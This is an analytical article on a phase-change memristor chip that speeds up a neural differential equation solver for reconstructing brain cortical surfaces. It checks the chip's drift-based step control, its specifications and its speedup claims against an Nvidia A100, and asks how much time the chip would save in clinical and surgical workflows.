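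2. The cell drifts by a predictable amount, which the team measured for each starting level. The conductance after drifting is the step length.
3. The network array computes the velocities, and the chip uses them and Δt to move the vertices.
4. If the estimated error is above the tolerance, the pulses and the drift repeat and give a shorter step. Otherwise the solver goes on from the new position.

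Maier names the formula for the third stage, a standard fourth-order method called RK4. It evaluates the network four times, giving velocities k₁ to k₄, and combines them:

new x = x + Δt × (k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄) / 6

For the earlier equation dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 1 with Δt = 0.18, the four velocities in RK4 are −1, −0.91, −0.9181 and −0.8347. They give a new x of 0.835272, and the exact answer is 0.835270. RK4 is far more accurate here than the simpler formulas used earlier, which is why solvers use it despite the extra evaluations.

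A cell that stores Δt could also do the multiplication in this formula. A voltage representing a velocity would drive a current through it proportional to Δt times that velocity, by the same law as in the weight array. This is consistent with Diao's report that the design reduces the need for multipliers, adders and buffers.

#### How far drift can move a step

Drift lowers conductance, so if a higher conductance represents a longer step, drift shortens the step, which is the right direction after a rejected attempt. But under the power law, conductance changes only slightly in a short time. With ν = 0.05 and a first reading one microsecond after the pulse, shortening the step by 10% takes about 8 microseconds, and halving it takes about one second. Shortening it from 1 to 0.18, as in the example, would take around 25 years.

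A larger exponent shrinks the step much faster, halving it in about a millisecond at ν = 0.1. Even so, pulses must make the big adjustments, while drift makes the fine ones between the levels that pulses can reach. Diao's term for the mechanism, fine-grained controllable conductance evolution, suggests the same arrangement. Because drift doesn't reverse, the chip needs a new pulse to lengthen the step when the path gets smoother.

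#### What the search saves

Maier writes that the hardware finds an acceptable step "without any digital comparison", but also that it repeats the search only if the error exceeds the tolerance, which requires a comparison. Most likely, a physical process in the hardware produces the candidate step and an ordinary circuit accepts or rejects it. RK4 doesn't estimate its own error, so the chip must get an estimate from a second formula or calculation, which Maier doesn't describe.

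TrendForce calls the step search the most time-consuming part of solving these systems. The search involves choosing the next step to try and running the network to find out whether that step is good enough. Drift can take over only the choice, which limits how much time it can save, and a rejected step still wastes its network evaluations. The digital formula is also better at choosing steps, because it uses the size of the error to jump almost directly to a suitable one, while a cell that merely drifts doesn't use the error at all.

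If all the vertices share one step length, a digital circuit can choose it with one division and one root per attempt, which takes perhaps a few dozen clock cycles. Replacing that arithmetic would save almost no time in a calculation that lasts more than two milliseconds. If each vertex has its own step length, the circuit would have to repeat the arithmetic for perhaps a hundred thousand vertices, and a physical shortcut would save much more time. Neither Maier nor Diao says which arrangement the chip uses or how many attempts it needs per accepted step, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from drift and how much from ordinary in-memory multiplication.

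#### Why a step length suits an imprecise cell

An error in a weight changes the answer. A step that is 3% shorter than planned only makes the solver take slightly more steps, and one that is 3% longer will usually still pass the error check. So it is sensible to set the step length with a device that can't hold an exact value.

This leniency holds only if the solver adds up the steps it really took, because it has to stop at the right moment. If a cell delivers 0.0055 and the controller records 0.005, the vertices move 10% further than they should. Random errors of this size mostly cancel over 200 steps, leaving a total error of about 0.7%, but an error in the same direction every time stays at 10%. A vertex that travels 0.6 mm could then overshoot by about 0.06 mm, half of CortexODE's average error on its own test scans.

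### The specifications and 106,000 clock cycles

Peking University and Diao agree on the main specifications, and Maier adds details of the network array:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 40 nanometers |
| Clock | 50 MHz, or 20 nanoseconds per cycle |
| Pipeline | 9 stages per integration step |
| Latency | 2.12 milliseconds per iteration, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ |
| Area of the computing arrays | 0.28 square millimeters |
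| Weight matrices | 32 × 32, 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 |
| Possible values per weight | 16 |

The chip's speed does not come from fast transistors, since chipmakers introduced 40-nanometer processes in about 2008 and a data-center GPU runs at well over 1,000 MHz.

At 50 MHz, 2.12 milliseconds is

0.00212 s × 50,000,000 cycles per second = 106,000 cycles

A pipeline works like an assembly line. One item takes nine cycles, or 180 nanoseconds, to pass through the nine stages, but a new item can enter on every cycle. Diao describes 2.12 milliseconds as the time for a single step and also as the time for a single iteration. That is nearly 12,000 times as long as one pass through the pipeline, so the two figures can't refer to the same "step".

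How the chip uses the 106,000 cycles has to be inferred. The simplest explanation is that an iteration moves every vertex in the mesh once, with one vertex entering the pipeline per cycle. The mesh would then have about 106,000 vertices, slightly fewer than the 120,000 to 160,000 in CortexODE's adult meshes. The chip would need enough hardware to work on all four RK4 evaluations at once, for different vertices. If it instead had a single array, and a two-layer network had to use that array eight times per vertex, the same number of cycles would cover only about 13,000 vertices.

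It is also plausible that the chip spends much of the time waiting for cells to drift, because the shorter drift times calculated above, about 8 microseconds and about a millisecond, would fit within one iteration.

One measurement on a mesh of a different size would show which explanation is right. A mesh with twice as many vertices would take about twice as long if processing vertices takes up the time, but hardly any longer if the chip is mostly waiting for drift.

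The area of 0.28 square millimeters, equal to a square about half a millimeter on each side, probably covers only the arrays that multiply by the weights and the arrays that set the step. Diao lists the pulse generators, converters and other surrounding circuits separately. Maier includes them in the 0.28, but Diao and the university were relaying the team's own description. In many in-memory designs the converters take up more room than the cells, so the complete chip may be several times larger.

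Accounts also differ on how closely the two jobs share hardware. Guangming Daily places them in parts of one array of 0.28 square millimeters, while the university refers to computing arrays and drift arrays. Separate arrays make more physical sense because the weight cells have to stay fixed while the step cells change, and the two kinds of cell need different pulses at different times.

### Temperature, wear and the commentary's questions

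Zheng and Valov end their commentary with three open questions about the chip.

The first question is whether the cells can reliably hold more levels, which would allow finer weights and less rounding. An eight-bit weight has 256 possible values, or 128 for each cell in a pair. Fitting 128 levels between 10 and 45 µS would put them 0.28 µS apart. Maier's "sub-microsiemens" spread is small compared with the present spacing but could easily be larger than 0.28 µS, and then neighboring levels would overlap. Designers can get around the limit by splitting a weight across several cells, but this takes more area and extra conversions.

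The second question is whether controlled drift stays stable over a wider range of temperatures. Heat makes amorphous GST conduct better and speeds up the rearrangement of its atoms. Warming the chip would therefore tend to shift many cells in the same direction, and such errors don't cancel from step to step. A sensor and a correction table might fix this, but someone has to show that they do, particularly for a device meant for an operating room or a robot.

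Their last question is how much accumulated drift error the numerical method can tolerate over long operation. Drift may be less of a problem for the step cells, since each search starts with fresh pulses. The weight cells are a more obvious worry, because the chip might produce an excellent surface a minute after programming and a worse one the next day unless it rewrites or rescales its weights.

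The team could have responded to the commentary in two later statements, one from Peking University on 20 July and one from Beijing University of Chemical Technology on 24 July. The second says that the scheme preserves computation accuracy, but neither gives a temperature range or an operating time, or addresses the question of more levels. These questions are normal for a first chip of its kind and don't cast doubt on the reported latency, but they bear on whether anyone could use the chip for months.

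Wear is another concern, though Zheng and Valov do not list it. Each SET or RESET pulse ages a cell slightly. A network's weights need few pulses once set, but the step cells need new ones for every search. At 2.12 milliseconds per iteration, a chip in continuous use completes about 472 iterations a second, or 41 million a day. Endurance figures for phase-change cells vary widely, but a cell that survives a billion cycles would last about 24 days if every iteration used it once. Spreading the work over many cells would extend this in proportion. Occasional brain scans would cause little wear, but a brain–computer interface that runs all day, which Yang has suggested as a use, would cause much more.

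### Earlier memristor solvers

In-memory multiplication was well established before this chip. In a review whose abstract appears in StorageNewsletter's *Phase-Change Memory for In-Memory Computing*, three IBM researchers call phase-change memory a leading technology for it. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) cites systems including a convolutional network that a team built entirely in memristor hardware in 2020, and Hermes, a phase-change computing core in a 14-nanometer process.

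Solvers for neural differential equations existed too. *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* (2025) describes one for a problem in particle physics. It stores its network weights in an array of resistive memory, where each cell has one transistor and one memory element. The array multiplies by these weights in analog form, as on the new chip. The digital half of the system is a separate commercial chip, a Xilinx ZC706, on the same board.

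That system could already avoid moving weights back and forth. In the 2026 chip, the memory cells also help choose the steps, and the pulse circuits and converters are now on the same piece of silicon. A board with two chips has to pass intermediate results between them, which takes time at each step, so integration could account for some of the gain over earlier hardware even without drift. Separating the two effects would require testing a version of the new chip with the same arrays and a digital step controller, and the abstract reports no such test.

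Cai has also applied this approach to Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, according to the Beijing university's statement. The system uses oscillations in vanadium dioxide devices to generate the frequencies and a second type of memristor to do the multiplication. Zheng and Valov expect more designs of this sort, such as random-number generators based on the unpredictable switching of other memristors. Using noise to generate random numbers is easier than using drift in a solver that has to meet a tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

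## Checking the comparison with the Nvidia A100

The chip's design makes a large speedup plausible, but the size of the speedup depends just as much on how long the A100 took. The abstract, the university's statement, the commentary in Science and the news reports contain much less about the A100 than about the new chip.

| Condition | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the work | "End-to-end NDS latency" for cortical surfaces | Whether start-up and data transfer count |
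| Origin of the times | Measurements and simulations | Which parts the team simulated |
| GPU | Nvidia A100 | Memory version and power limit |
| GPU software | A neural dynamical system | Solver library and any tuning |
| Arithmetic precision | 16 values per weight on the chip | The GPU's precision |
| Scans at once | Nothing | The number on either machine |
| Error tolerance | From 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ | Its units, and how each solver applies it |
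| Mesh resolution | "As reported in the paper" | The number of vertices |

### How long the A100 took

Multiplying the chip's time by the speedup gives the A100's time, but one has to know which chip time goes with which speedup.

| What the range might apply to | A100 time at 50.38 | A100 time at 478.18 |
|---|---|---|
| A 426-millisecond reconstruction | 21.5 s | 204 s |
| A 2.12-millisecond iteration | 0.11 s | 1.01 s |
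| Reconstructions of 426 milliseconds (low end) and 3.8 milliseconds (high end) | 21.5 s | 1.8 s |

Only the last row matches the 1.8 to 21 seconds that Maier reports for the GPU, so the two ends of the range seem to belong to different accuracy settings. The loose setting's tolerance is 10⁻¹, a million times the strict setting's 10⁻⁷. Guangming Daily linked the 478.18 figure to "high-fidelity" reconstruction, but going by these times, it belongs to the least demanding setting.

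The error that a tolerance of 10⁻¹ allows depends on the units. If the team used the rescaled coordinates described earlier, it is about 10 mm. The surfaces need to move only about 0.6 mm on average, so the solver would accept almost any step. If the units are millimeters, 10⁻¹ is a reasonable 0.1 mm, but 10⁻⁷ is a tenth of a nanometer, roughly the width of an atom. Either way, one end of the range comes from a tolerance that nobody would need for a brain scan.

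Mixing the settings by dividing the GPU's slowest time by the chip's fastest would give an even bigger number, about 5,500. This is not far from the unexplained 5,089 in Science's editorial summary, so that figure may come from a similar mismatch, though nothing confirms it.

### Why the speedup grows at the loose setting

Loosening the tolerance from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ makes the chip about 112 times faster but the GPU only about 12 times faster. That difference raises the chip's speedup over the GPU from 50 to 478, and it has at least two possible explanations.

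The GPU may have a fixed cost that doesn't depend on the number of steps, such as starting the program, compiling it on first use or copying in the scan. Suppose the chip's time has no such part and both machines take the same steps. The speedup on the steps alone is then

(21 − 1.8) ÷ (0.426 − 0.0038) ≈ 45

at both settings. The steps would account for only 0.17 of the GPU's 1.8 seconds at the loose setting, and the other 1.6 seconds would be the fixed cost. People who benchmark GPUs usually run the program once before timing it, to keep start-up out of the result. If the team didn't, or if the chip's 3.8 milliseconds leaves out equivalent work, a like-for-like figure at the loose setting would be nearer 45 than 478.

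Alternatively, the chip's iterations may be shorter at the loose tolerance. At the strict tolerance, the chip's total time amounts to about 200 iterations at the published 2.12 milliseconds each. If the GPU also does 200, each of its iterations takes about 105 milliseconds, and its 1.8 seconds at the loose tolerance is enough for about 17. If the chip also does 17 at that tolerance, each takes 0.22 milliseconds, about a tenth of the published figure. This could happen if the chip spends most of a strict iteration searching for an acceptable step or waiting for its cells to drift. The 478 would then reflect a real advantage at loose tolerances.

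Timing both machines at a few tolerances in between, and counting the steps, would settle the matter.

### The earlier chips as a second test

The abstract also reports that the new chip was 3.82 to 36.27 times faster than earlier application-specific chips (ASICs). This comparison looks like an independent check. Diao and Guangming Daily both report that the machines did the same computation. Peking University calls the earlier chips state-of-the-art but doesn't name them.

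At first the numbers seem inconsistent. If the ratios applied to one 2.12-millisecond iteration, the best earlier hardware would need 3.82 × 2.12 = 8.1 milliseconds, but the new chip is supposed to be the first to take less than 10. The slowest earlier hardware would need 77 milliseconds, yet Cai and colleagues put the latency of existing systems at hundreds of milliseconds.

The ratios make more sense for full reconstructions. Multiplying 426 milliseconds by 3.82 gives 1.6 seconds, and multiplying 3.8 milliseconds by 36.27 gives 138 milliseconds. Dividing the GPU range by the ASIC range also suggests that both describe the same pair of settings:

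50.38 ÷ 3.82 = 13.19

478.18 ÷ 36.27 = 13.18

At both settings, the earlier hardware is about 13.2 times faster than the A100. The two results agree to within rounding, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. An existing dedicated chip would therefore already have provided a factor of about 13 over the GPU, and the new design accounts for only the remaining factor of 3.8 to 36. At the strict tolerance, which is the one highlighted in the abstract, that remaining factor is 3.8.

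But two different machines would not normally keep such an exact ratio while the workload changes twelvefold. The team may have estimated one machine's time from the other's, for instance by applying a published speedup of about 13 to the A100's times. Any weakness in the GPU baseline would then also affect the ASIC comparison, so it would not be a second test. Or the team may have calculated both times by multiplying the number of steps by a constant time per step. That would be evidence against a large fixed overhead on the GPU and for shorter iterations on the chip.

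#### Power and energy

The new chip also drew 11.75 to 24.73 times less power than the earlier ones. The energy saving of about 45-fold mentioned earlier comes from multiplying the low ends of the power and speed ranges. Multiplying the high ends gives about 900-fold, but the abstract doesn't pair those figures, so they may not belong together. If the team used "power" loosely to mean energy per job, the saving is only 11.75 to 24.73 times.

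The abstract gives no power figure for the GPU comparison, so a similar calculation isn't possible there. Live in the Future gives the A100's rating as 400 watts, so a 21-second run would use at most 8,400 joules, not the 95,600 that the site calculated. The chip probably uses far less. Even if it drew 10 watts, a lot for such a small circuit, it would use only about 4 joules in 426 milliseconds. A fair total would also include the energy used by the computer that prepares the scan and feeds the chip.

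### What simulation could leave out

Maier writes that the end-to-end tests combined "measured hardware latency with system-level simulation". The team probably timed an iteration on the chip, then used a simulation to work out how many iterations a brain needs and how long the rest of the process takes. This is a sensible way to evaluate a prototype, but it can miss some delays.

The time spent moving data is the easiest to estimate. A scan of six million voxels takes about 12 megabytes at 16 bits per voxel, and the coordinates of 150,000 vertices add about 2 megabytes. Loading both over a modest link of one gigabyte per second would take 14 milliseconds. At the strict setting, the speedup would fall only from 49 to 48. At the loose setting, the chip's time would rise from 3.8 milliseconds to almost 18, and the speedup would fall from 474 to about 100. The A100 has to load the same data,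 but its link is more than twenty times as fast.

A simulation can also undercount iterations. Noise in the memory cells and rounding in the converters can cause a good step to be rejected, and each rejection adds time. If the simulated cells were less noisy than the real ones, the real chip would take longer than the simulated one. Designers sometimes overestimate the run time instead, by assuming slower memory or wider safety margins than the finished system needs.

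### How fast GPUs do this job elsewhere

Published running times provide an outside check on the A100 baseline. The newest come from Moradkhani and Bouix, who timed six methods in October 2026. The neural-network stage alone, for all four surfaces, took 0.594 seconds with SimCortex v2, 0.685 with V2C, 0.784 with CortexODE, 3.491 with CorticalFlow++, 5.386 with CorticalFlow and 6.792 with V2C-Flow. In July 2025, Moradkhani and colleagues had measured 0.28 seconds for the first version of SimCortex, 0.77 for V2C and 0.70 for CorticalFlow++.

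CorticalFlow++ therefore took five times as long in the newer test as in the older one, although two researchers took part in both. V2C's time hardly changed. Differences in hardware, settings and what the timing includes can evidently change a GPU baseline by a factor of five, even when nobody is trying to slow it down.

| GPU method | GPU time | GPU time ÷ 426 ms | GPU time ÷ 3.8 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
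| SimCortex | 0.28 s | 0.66 | 74 |
| SimCortex v2 | 0.594 s | 1.4 | 156 |
| CortexODE | 0.784 s | 1.8 | 206 |
| V2C-Flow | 6.792 s | 16 | 1,787 |
| A100 baseline, strict | 21 s | 49 | n/a |
| A100 baseline, loose | 1.8 s | n/a | 474 |

At its strict setting, the chip is slower than the first SimCortex was on a GPU and only slightly faster than SimCortex v2, whose accuracy is among the best available. These methods use different algorithms and may not have run on an A100, so the table doesn't measure how well the chip speeds up a neural dynamical system. It is more relevant to a laboratory that needs brain surfaces and can use any method to produce them. No public account gives the quality of the chip's surfaces at the loose setting. The right-hand column would matter more if they were good.

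CortexODE allows a closer comparison because it also moves its vertices with a neural differential equation. With its usual 20 simple steps for each of four surfaces, it evaluates its network 80 times, or about once every 10 milliseconds. The chip's method needs four evaluations per iteration, so 200 iterations would take CortexODE's network about 8 seconds. The A100 baseline took 21 seconds, which looks slow but plausible, since one would expect differences of this size between programs. It takes 21 seconds rather than one mainly because of its strict tolerance.

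The team could have reported a larger speedup by comparing the chip with FreeSurfer, the conventional software. Maier puts FreeSurfer at about 12,000 seconds on 16 processor cores, roughly 28,000 times the chip's 426 milliseconds. But FreeSurfer's time covers the whole job, starting from the raw scan. The neural-network methods also take much longer when they start from the raw scan, between 24 seconds for CortexODE and 174 for SimCortex v2.

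### The software on the GPU

Programs that solve the same equations on the same GPU can differ greatly in speed. In *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations*, Berry and colleagues introduced a solver library called MODAX and compared it with three others, including torchdiffeq. MODAX was 30 times faster than Diffrax, a popular library, on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model from weather research. It was more than 700 times faster on the Robertson system, a model of a chemical reaction with very fast and very slow parts. Part of that larger gain comes from a better numerical method rather than from programming.

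Much of the difference comes from how each program divides up the work. Starting a small program on the GPU, called a kernel, adds a fixed delay of several microseconds. Diffrax launches several kernels per step, while MODAX launches a single kernel that runs through all the steps. MODAX also groups the equations in batches of 32, so a slow equation holds up only 31 others.

These results don't carry over directly to a brain mesh, because Berry and colleagues solved huge numbers of tiny equations, for which fixed overhead matters most. At 5 microseconds each, about 20,000 launches would be needed to fill the baseline's 105 milliseconds per iteration, so launch overhead alone is unlikely to explain that time.

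The arithmetic doesn't explain the 105 milliseconds either. Assume the network has three layers of 128 × 128 weights, the largest size Maier mentions, and the mesh has the 106,000 vertices suggested by the chip's clock cycles. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, an iteration needs

3 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 4 evaluations × 106,000 vertices ≈ 42 billion operations

Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion single-precision operations per second. At that speed, this computation would take about 2 milliseconds, the same as on the new chip. A network the size of CortexODE's, which also processes small pieces of the scan, would take about 14 milliseconds.

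No real program runs at full speed on layers this small. But if tuned software reached a quarter of full speed, the strict reconstruction would take between 1.7 and 11 seconds, and the speedup would be between 4 and 27 instead of 50. This estimate ignores rejected steps and the time needed to fetch pieces of the scan from memory, and it relies on a guess at the number of layers. It still suggests the choice of GPU software affects the strict result more than anything else on the list.

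#### Precision

A tolerance of 10⁻⁷ is close to the limit of the GPU's usual number format, single precision. This format uses 32 bits, and neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. When a solver's coordinates are around 1, an error of 10⁻⁷ is therefore hard to distinguish from rounding error. The solver may reject good steps, or the programmer may switch to double precision (64 bits), which halves the A100's speed for ordinary arithmetic.

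If the team ran the GPU in double precision, some of the speedup comes from the GPU doing more precise arithmetic than the chip's 16-value weights allow. A fairer comparison would run the network in low precision and keep the positions and error estimates in high precision. One MODAX solver has a similar option, which does the computationally intensive matrix work in single precision and the rest in double. The A100 also has special circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, rated at 16 times its ordinary single-precision speed. Using them for the network would lower the ratio, but by less than a factor of 16, because they wouldn't speed up the other work.

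The two solvers may also have applied the tolerance differently. MODAX takes the root mean square of the error over all the variables, so a few can exceed the limit if the rest are well below it. A solver that checks the vertex with the largest error takes shorter steps at the same nominal tolerance of 10⁻⁷. If the GPU used the stricter rule and the chip used the more lenient one, the ratio would be too high.

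### Newer GPUs

The A100 was six years old when the paper appeared. Nvidia's ratings for the server versions of three generations are:

| GPU | Introduced | Single-precision operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 19.5 trillion | 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2024 | about 75 trillion | about 8 TB/s | 1,000 W |

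A newer GPU gets most of its extra speed from having more arithmetic units and faster memory. It helps less with a chain of small steps, since each step has to wait for the previous one and a launch still takes several microseconds. If a step consists of 40 launches, each with 5 microseconds of overhead and 2 microseconds of computing, it takes 280 microseconds. Tripling the computing speed cuts this to 227 microseconds, which makes the step only 1.2 times faster. If each launch does 100 microseconds of computing instead, the same upgrade makes the step 2.7 times faster.

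The strict A100 baseline looks more like the second case, because its iterations are too long for launch overhead to dominate. An H100 might therefore cut the 50-fold speedup to around 20-fold, unless the A100 was mostly waiting for the main processor. A fixed start-up time would shrink much less on an H100, so the 478-fold speedup might hardly change.

An A100 was still a reasonable choice. Many laboratories have one, and export rules restrict which newer Nvidia GPUs researchers in China can buy. The new chip also uses a 40-nanometer process, which is much older than the A100's 7-nanometer one, so a version made with a modern process might be faster too.

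### Scans at once and the size of the mesh

The reported ratio compares latencies, presumably for one scan at a time. If the A100 could process eight scans together in 30 seconds at the strict setting, it would average 3.75 seconds per scan, and the chip's throughput would be about 9 times higher instead of 49. The batch size and time here are hypothetical, but processing scans together would reduce the chip's advantage over any GPU that one scan doesn't fully occupy.

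The chip's supporters could reply that many chips can be used together. Live in the Future gives the A100's area as 826 square millimeters, nearly 3,000 times the 0.28 square millimeters of the chip's computing arrays. A comparison per square millimeter or per dollar might therefore favor the chip even if the GPU handles many scans at once. The comparison would have to include the chip's converters, control circuits and memory, which the 0.28 square millimeters probably leaves out.

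Mesh resolution also affects the speedup. A GPU with idle units can process some extra vertices in little extra time, so if the chip's time grows in proportion to the number of vertices, a finer mesh would tend to lower the speedup. If the chip mostly waits for drift, a finer mesh could raise it. Zheng and Valov were right to tie the result to the paper's mesh resolution, but readers need the number of vertices to apply that condition.

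### Nobody has repeated the test

No independent replication or detailed criticism of the GPU baseline appears to have been published by early December 2026. Maier warns that the speedup is limited to this integration step and this geometry pipeline, but reports no new timings. Live in the Future gets the A100's time wrong, but rightly calls for an independent test on identical datasets and hardware.

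Anyone with an A100, the trained network and some scans could repeat the GPU's half of the comparison without the new chip, and most of the open questions are about that half. Spurio Mancini set a useful example in September 2026 with the solver project *GRADSOLVE*, releasing notebooks that let readers rerun its speed comparisons with two rival libraries on their own hardware. None of the accounts of the brain chip mentions anything similar for the A100 test.

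## Working out how much of the whole job gets faster

Even if the 478-fold speedup is right, it applies to only one stage of the work. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, and a new machine does one 20-second stage 10 times faster. That stage now takes 2 seconds and the other 80 seconds are unchanged, so the whole job takes 82 seconds and is only 1.22 times faster.

To write this as a formula, call the old total time 1. If a share p of that time gets s times faster, the new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and

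overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the speedup from adding more processors to a computer. However large s becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the time that gets faster | Overall, if s = 50 | Overall, if s = 478 |
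|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 34 | 83 |

Until the accelerated stage takes up well over 90% of the job, it hardly matters whether the chip is 50 or 478 times faster.

### Inside the computation

Amdahl's law also applies within the solver. If moving the network's weights takes a quarter of the solver's delay, as Zheng and Valov estimate, eliminating that movement would make the solver at most 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast.

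A system that is 50.38 times faster finishes in about 2% of the old time, so the parts it doesn't speed up can't have taken more than about 2% of that time. For a speedup of 478.18 times, the limit is about 0.2%. Even if the chip eliminates weight movement, it must do the other three quarters of the work about 38 times faster (0.75 × 50.38) to reach the low end of the reported range and about 359 times faster to reach the high end.

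Zheng and Valov mention that each adaptive step requires reading, temporary storage, multiplying and writing. The chip's design plausibly speeds up all four, but no one has publicly reported how long each one takes. The other three quarters could also include delays that have little to do with memory, such as start-up time or poorly tuned software on the A100.

The smallest gain over earlier dedicated chips is easier to explain. A 3.82-fold speedup cuts the old time by 74%. Eliminating weight movement could account for 25 percentage points of that, and a faster search for the step length might account for much of the rest. The largest gain, 36.27-fold, cuts the time by 97%. These calculations assume that the one-quarter estimate applies to both the A100 and the earlier chips at every tolerance, which the commentary doesn't specify.

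### From the scan to the surface

The solver needs a starting mesh, which takes time to make. In the test by Moradkhani and Bouix, on an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU, CortexODE took 24.150 seconds to go from raw scan to finished surfaces, and its neural surface step took 0.784 seconds of that, or 3.2%. If a chip made that step instant, the whole pipeline would run 1.03 times faster. V2C-Flow's surface step took 6.792 of 138.259 seconds, so making it instant would make that pipeline 1.05 times faster.

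The A100 baseline was slower than CortexODE at this step, which leaves the chip more to gain. Suppose its scans needed the same 23.4 seconds of preparation as CortexODE's:

| Setting | With the A100 | With the chip | Speedup of the surface step | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tolerance | 44.4 s | 23.8 s | 49 | 1.9 |
| Loose tolerance | 25.2 s | 23.4 s | 474 | 1.08 |

The 478-fold speedup saves less than two seconds per brain, because the A100 needs only 1.8 seconds at the loose tolerance, while the 50-fold speedup saves more than 20 seconds.

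A laboratory that still runs FreeSurfer could save far more time by changing its software. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (2026) reports that FreeSurfer took an average of 6.11 hours per scan, based on the logs of 1,500 successful runs. CortexODE takes 24 seconds without a new chip, which is about 900 times faster, but the two programs don't produce the same output. FreeSurfer's last stage takes 1.97 hours and includes labeling the regions of the cortex. Researchers need those labels to say where the cortex has thinned. A laboratory that kept that stage would still wait about two hours per scan, however quickly it produced the surfaces.

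### From the patient to the report

In medicine, for example, one hospital's MRI protocol for patients referred for memory loss takes 16 minutes 11 seconds, according to Gil, Tabari and colleagues (2025) in *Deep-learning-accelerated T1-MPRAGE MRI for quantification and visual grading of cerebral volume*. A radiologist then has to interpret the images. Gunzer, Brandi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 neuroradiologists for *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, and 14 said that a non-emergency MRI report took them "under 30 minutes", the next option up from "under 10".

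| Stage | With the A100 | With the chip |
|---|---|---|
| MRI examination | 971 s | 971 s |
| Preparing the scan | 23 s | 23 s |
| Surface reconstruction, strict tolerance | 21 s | 0.4 s |
| Reading the images and writing the report | 1,200 s | 1,200 s |
| Total | 2,215 s | 2,195 s |

The whole process gets 0.9% faster. At the loose tolerance the gain is 0.08%.

This calculation assumes that each stage immediately follows the last, that the report takes 20 minutes, that CortexODE's preparation time carries over, and that the radiologist wants a cortical surface. The first assumption is the least realistic, and it makes the chip's gain look larger. Gunzer and colleagues asked clinicians how long they usually waited for a non-emergency MRI report. Of the 56 who answered, none usually got one within an hour, and 22 usually waited more than a day. Adding a one-hour wait to the calculation reduces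 the gain to less than 0.4%.

More favorable assumptions don't change the result much. The fastest scan in *Optimizing ultra-rapid compressed-sensing MPRAGE acquisitions for brain morphometry* (2026) took 47 seconds, compared with the usual five to six minutes. With that scan, no other images and no radiologist, the strict total falls from 91 to 71 seconds, a speedup of 1.3. If the preparation also took no time, the speedup would be 1.4.

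Gil and colleagues' results show the same effect. They used deep learning to cut the main structural scan from 5 minutes 21 seconds to 2 minutes 11 seconds, which made it almost two and a half times faster. The full protocol went from 16 minutes 11 seconds to 14 minutes 11 seconds, so it was only 1.14 times faster. This two-minute saving is still about six times what the chip would save.

### Surgical navigation

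The chip would help most where new data arrive quickly and somebody has to act on the result immediately, as seems to be the case in brain surgery. Yang told Guangming Daily that the chip offers hardware "that can operate in real time for intraoperative neuronavigation" (Chik's translation), and Zheng and Valov also expect it to help surgeons track the cortical surface.

A neuronavigation system lines up an MRI scan taken before surgery with the patient's head, so that when the surgeon touches a point, the screen shows where it is on the scan. This works as long as the brain keeps its position and shape. Once the surgeon opens the skull and the dura, the tough membrane under it, pressure drops, fluid drains away and the brain sags. Removing a tumor deforms the brain further, and surgeons call these changes brain shift.

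Estimates of brain shift vary. The review *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* (2026) gives an average of 4.6 mm at the cortical surface after the dura is open. *Intraoperative Imaging Modalities and Compensation for Brain Shift in Tumor Resection Surgery* (Bayer et al., 2017) cites shifts of up to 23.8 mm after tumor removal, but describes the movement as slow and continuous. *Comparing the Rates of Further Resection After Intraoperative MRI Visualisation* (Madani, Fonseka et al., 2025) cites shifts of more than 10 mm within an hour of opening the dura.

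At a steady 10 mm an hour, the brain would move about 0.06 mm in the 21 seconds the A100 takes, far less than the width of a one-millimeter voxel. Some movements are more sudden, but the surgeon would first need a new image to see them.

#### Where the delay comes from

Getting that image takes much longer than 21 seconds. Frisk, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Intraoperative MRI without an intraoperative MRI suite*, timed 24 operations in Stockholm in which staff temporarily closed the wound and took the patient to a scanner three floors below. The median time from deciding to scan until reopening the wound was 68 minutes, including 20 minutes of imaging. After the patient returned to the operating room, the surgeon took a median of 14 minutes to reopen the wound if no visible tumor was left, and 26 minutes if the patient needed more surgery. Frisk and colleagues attribute the difference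 to making a new navigation plan.

*Full-course resection control strategy in glioma surgery* puts each session at about 30 to 70 minutes, even with a dedicated scanner next to the operating table. If a hospital added surface reconstruction to the Stockholm procedure, using the chip instead of an A100 would shorten the total time, 68 minutes plus computing, by about 0.5%. If the brain kept shifting at 10 mm an hour while the wound was closed, it could move more than 4 mm in the 26 minutes before the surgeon reopened the wound.

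Ultrasound is faster and cheaper, and surgeons can repeat it as often as they like. *Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (Rai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation in Mumbai on a tumor near the nerve fibers that control movement. After the surgeons removed the tumor, the uncorrected navigation showed those fibers running through the middle of the empty cavity. The surgeons then paused while commercial software lined up the old MRI with a new ultrasound scan. The corrected image showed the fibers at the cavity's edge, which agreed with electrical tests during the operation. The software moves the MRI as a rigid block, so it can't fully correct for changes in the brain's shape.

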